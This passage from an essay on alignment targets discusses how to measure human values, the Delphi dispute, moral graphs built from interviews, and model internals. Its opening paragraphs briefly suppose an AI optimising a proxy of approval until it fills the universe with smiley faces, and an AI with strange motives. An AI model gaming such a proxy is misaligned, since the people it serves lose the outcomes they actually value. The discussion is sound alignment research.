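A reading of values is most likely to be wrong about unusual options, because researchers measure its correlation with human values on ordinary cases. Donald Hobson notes in the comments on *Alignment By Default* that in everyday life, human values correlate with smiles, presses of a reward button and perhaps money in the bank. A system that optimised the signal they share hard enough might fill the universe with tiny smiley faces. Wentworth replies that a true natural abstraction should not fail in this way, but he accepts that the unit researchers pick out may not be the whole concept.

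The danger is much smaller if the system uses the reading only to rule options out. If it rejects every option with a below-average reading and chooses at random from the rest, expected approval is only about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, but the chance of choosing the faulty option is about 1 in 500. Carlsmith makes a similar case for AIs that follow instructions and refuse certain kinds of action, since they can tolerate errors in their motives that would be disastrous in a system trying to shape the whole future. He still considers relying on such refusals extremely dangerous when AIs are smarter than people and have strange motives.

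## Would the measurement show what an AI ought to aim at?

Suppose an instrument had none of the faults described so far and measured exactly how people write about every practice in every community. To turn its readings into an alignment target, a developer would still have to decide what people believe, what they would think on reflection, how to combine their views and whether those views are right.

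### From what people write to what is right

People write about many things they do not believe or approve of. Suppose a newspaper reports every attack on a minority and condemns each one. The minority's names will often appear near words such as "attack" and "killed". In word vectors trained on the newspaper, the names will end up closer to unpleasant words, much as they would if its journalists despised the minority. The vectors capture the association accurately in both cases, but it comes from prejudice only in the second.

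Beliefs also change as people learn more. A woman may oppose a needle exchange on her street because she expects it to attract drug dealing, then support it after seeing what happened in a similar town. An accurate reading today would show only her opposition. To predict her later view, a developer would have to know which of her reasons depend on facts and which evidence she would trust.

The developer then has to turn many people's views into one policy, and even complete knowledge of those views may not be enough. In this invented example, three equally large groups rank the ways an assistant could respond to someone who is thinking of leaving their religion:

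| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Give facts | Ask questions | Suggest someone to talk to |
| B | Ask questions | Suggest someone to talk to | Give facts |
| C | Suggest someone to talk to | Give facts | Ask questions |

Groups A and C prefer facts to questions, A and B prefer questions to a suggestion, and B and C prefer a suggestion to facts. Whatever the developer chooses, two thirds of the people would rather have something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. Breaking one requires a rule from outside the rankings, such as giving more weight to the people most affected.

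Finally, people can agree on something and be wrong. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of prejudice against Roma, which most people hold in some parts of Europe. An accurate reading there would show approval of discrimination. Showing that the discrimination is wrong requires a moral argument.

### What a target could follow

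The simplest proposal is that an AI system should follow the norms people already have. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues) mentions researchers who trained a model on Chinese laws and texts about morality. Following existing norms makes a system predictable and gives its developers less room to impose their own opinions. But it also preserves whatever is wrong with those norms, so an assistant built this way in the American South of 1850 would have defended slavery.

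Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed instead that an AI should work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wish to be. He calls this coherent extrapolated volition, and it applies only where people's improved wishes converge. Klingefjord and colleagues object that nobody has explained how an AI would work this out. They also worry that an AI inferring wishes from observing people would pursue a goal that nobody could audit.

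Others want people to set the target together through a fair procedure. Talat and colleagues argue that societies form their ethical views through continuing debate and dissent, so no one can extract them from public opinion at a single moment. A fair procedure gives people who lose an argument some reason to accept the outcome. But it can still lead to a bad decision, and someone has to choose who takes part and what they discuss.

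An accurate reading would be almost the whole target under the first proposal, but only a starting point for reflection or debate under the other two.

Researchers seldom make clear in their papers which of these they mean. Smart and colleagues began with four influential papers on alignment, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 in which values are central. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered a fixed set of questions about it.

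| What the paper does | Share of papers (%) |
|---|---|
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79 |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82 |
| Treats values as measurable | 90 |
| Names no specific group whose values the AI should follow | 91 |

The figure for preferences partly reflects the sampling, because the starting papers are mainly about training models on human feedback. The first figure is also approximate, since pairs of readers agreed only 75 percent of the time on whether a paper defines values. Even so, the gap is large. In one of the starting papers, Ouyang and colleagues are unusually frank that they trained GPT-3 on the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers". If a project does not specify whose values it means, nobody can tell whom to survey to check its readings.

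### The dispute over Delphi

Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, provoked the best-known argument about learning ethics from text. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes how the system was trained on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations by online workers. Unlike a probe, Delphi is a language model that generates its verdicts as text. It calls killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. Its verdicts matched the workers' judgments in 92.8 percent of new examples, compared with 60.2 percent for GPT-3. The public sent its online demo more than four million queries.

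Talat and colleagues reject the whole task, however accurate the system is. They say the examples mix morality with other matters. Delphi, for instance, calls it "bad" for someone with a soy allergy to drink soy milk, which is unhealthy rather than unethical. They also object to treating the average judgment as the correct one. When visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox, the average came very close because the ox had a definite weight that anyone could check, but moral questions have no comparable measure.

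They also argue that a system that gives moral verdicts cannot merely describe opinion, because calling an act wrong implies that one should not do it. An earlier version of the critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021), gives an example of how easily description becomes endorsement. Three of Delphi's creators had marked some of its answers as approximately correct, including its advice against coffee during pregnancy, although medical opinion on this is divided. Users also cannot argue with Delphi, and no particular person is accountable for what it writes.

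Much of this criticism does not apply to measurement itself. Talat and colleagues mention the Darmstadt group's research separately, as an attempt to find out what models already represent. They accept that a representative collection of judgments might help describe a population's ethical views, if researchers justify the method by comparing it with surveys and other established methods. The criticism would apply once a developer used a reading of model internals as a target.

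In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues respond that they only want to describe moral common sense. They say that conclusions about how people or machines ought to act would need further argument, and that society must decide whether applications should follow universal or local standards. Their approach comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that we look for common patterns in many people's moral judgments. Rawls later added that general principles of justice should also correct those judgments.

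Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, concede that a system built only from collected judgments takes on the prejudices its annotators share. Delphi's annotators were mostly educated white Americans, and *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) found that Delphi tends to reproduce the moral principles of their demographic groups.

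To measure the prejudice, the researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 percent of them, but with only 0.2 percent when "have" was changed to "should have". The researchers suggest that the model has learned people's ideals as well as their biases. Some of the difference may reflect the wording, since "people from North Korea have the right" can be read as a false claim about the law there.

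The test counts every disagreement as an error because the researchers assumed that everyone should have all the rights in the declaration. They took that standard from a United Nations document and could not have derived it from the 1.7 million judgments. The researchers themselves also decided which subjects needed new judgments. They had workers correct Delphi's answers to some 78,000 queries from the public, many of them about gender, race and other identities. An improved version trained on those corrections had error rates of 0.7 and 0.1 percent.

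Both sides therefore agree that collected judgments are not enough to establish what is right. They disagree about whether a system like Delphi can remain descriptive, and Talat and colleagues have the better argument. A user who asks "Should I do this?" and reads "It's wrong" has received advice, even though the demo carried a warning not to use it that way. A descriptive answer would have been "Most of the American workers we asked thought this was wrong."

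### Asking people directly

Klingefjord and colleagues designed their interviews to collect people's reasons as well as their opinions. They describe a value by what a person pays attention to when choosing. In a talk on the work, Klingefjord gave the example of two people being honest. One notices whether they can fully stand behind what they are saying, while the other considers whether the listener might take it too strongly. The method treats these as different values, although both people would say they value honesty.

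The researchers call the result a *moral graph*, and they build it in three steps:

1. **Interview.** Participants choose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. One comes from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son refuses to do his homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the rioters used on 6 January. GPT-4 asks participants what a good answer should take into account. If someone replies with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asks about a choice they have made themselves or a person they admire. It then writes a short "values card", which they can edit.

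2. **Comparison.** GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another. Each participant reads three and judges whether the person in the story became wiser. If a majority agrees, the researchers add a link from the first value to the second for that kind of situation.

3. **Ranking.** PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages, scores the values. A value gains more from being judged wiser than a high-scoring value than from being judged wiser than a low-scoring one.

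The third step can give a different result from counting votes. Suppose that, on the homework question, 60 people consider patience wiser than strictness, and 10 consider finding out what bothers the boy wiser than patience. Patience wins on votes. In a simplified version of PageRank, each value starts with one point and passes 85 percent of its total to the value that people judged wiser:

- strictness: 1
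- patience: 1 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.85
- finding out what bothers him: 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 ≈ 2.57

Finding out what bothers him now comes first. This lets a good idea overtake a popular one, but it also lets a few people's votes decide the top of the ranking.

The sample of 500 people was representative of Americans in age, sex and political affiliation. Of the participants, 97 percent completed a card, and the median time for the whole process was 15 minutes. The final graph had 85 values and 100 links. When participants saw where their own value was on the graph, 89 percent thought its position was fair, and about 75 percent said they had gained respect for the other participants. The graph contained only one small cycle like Condorcet's. The researchers ignored it and suggest settling such cases by voting or with separate models for different users.

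The researchers also looked for signs that the method detects relevant experience. In the 60 interviews with women who had had an abortion or considered one, the value expressed most often was "informed autonomy". As they added more people's judgments, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. This is encouraging, but the evidence covers only one value on one topic.

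The stories are the weakest part of the method. The researchers designed them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been responding to how persuasively GPT-4 wrote them. One way to test this is to write an equally persuasive story for the opposite change and see whether people reject it. The researchers acknowledge this risk and note that the method might not work as well in countries with very different cultures. They also had not yet trained a model on the graph.

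### What interviews and internals can each provide

A values card contains reasons that other people can examine. A model's internal reading of −0.3 for abortion does not show whether people are concerned about a fetus, a frightened girl or the law. The participants also knew they were helping to decide how an AI should behave, but most people whose writing ends up in a training corpus never agreed to that. Participants could also correct a card that misrepresented them. Five hundred Americans cannot consent on behalf of everyone else, but a larger or more international process could include more people, whereas collecting more text would not give its writers any say in how a developer uses it.

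Reading a model's internals scales better than interviewing people. Asking 500 people three questions takes about 125 hours of their time, at 15 minutes each, while a researcher with a working probe could score thousands of practices in an afternoon. Models trained on old books can also provide evidence about people who have died, and a sparse autoencoder might reveal a distinction that no interviewer had thought to ask about. But text represents people unequally, so these advantages are most useful where someone can check the result.

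### Suggesting questions, checking surveys and auditing documents

The safest use of internals is to suggest questions for people to answer. Suppose a dictionary contains separate features for breaking a promise to someone who will find out and to someone who never will, such as a dying parent. Interviewers could ask whether the difference matters and why. If the features turn out to be meaningless, they have wasted a question, but no AI system has acted on them. Interviewers cannot tell from the features whether their list of questions is complete, because rare values may have no feature of their own.

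Internals could also help to check surveys, since the two methods make different mistakes. Suppose 20 percent of respondents say they would mind having a Roma neighbour, while a reading calibrated on other questions suggests 50 percent. Either people are hiding a prejudice or the text exaggerates it, and researchers could find out which with a *list experiment*. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, the other half see the same four plus the sensitive one, and everyone reports only how many they agree with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.6, the difference of 0.5 means that about 50 percent agree with the sensitive statement, which supports the reading.

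The third use is to audit a written target. Developers could write a vague word such as "good" or "wise" into a constitution and have the model interpret it in each situation. Klingefjord and colleagues think this could work, but they object that nobody would know what values the model was applying or be able to ensure that they were the best values rather than average or biased ones.

Reading a model's internals might help with the first objection. Suppose a constitution requires respect for "autonomy". Its writers could draft cases about a patient refusing treatment, a teenager choosing a career and an employee turning down overtime. If the model's representation of autonomy responds to the patient's case but not the employee's, they could add a sentence about work. They should also give the model the same cases and read its answers, which is easier and may reveal the same problem. The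 second objection would remain, because an audit can show only whether the model understands the document as its writers intended, and they may have intended the wrong thing.
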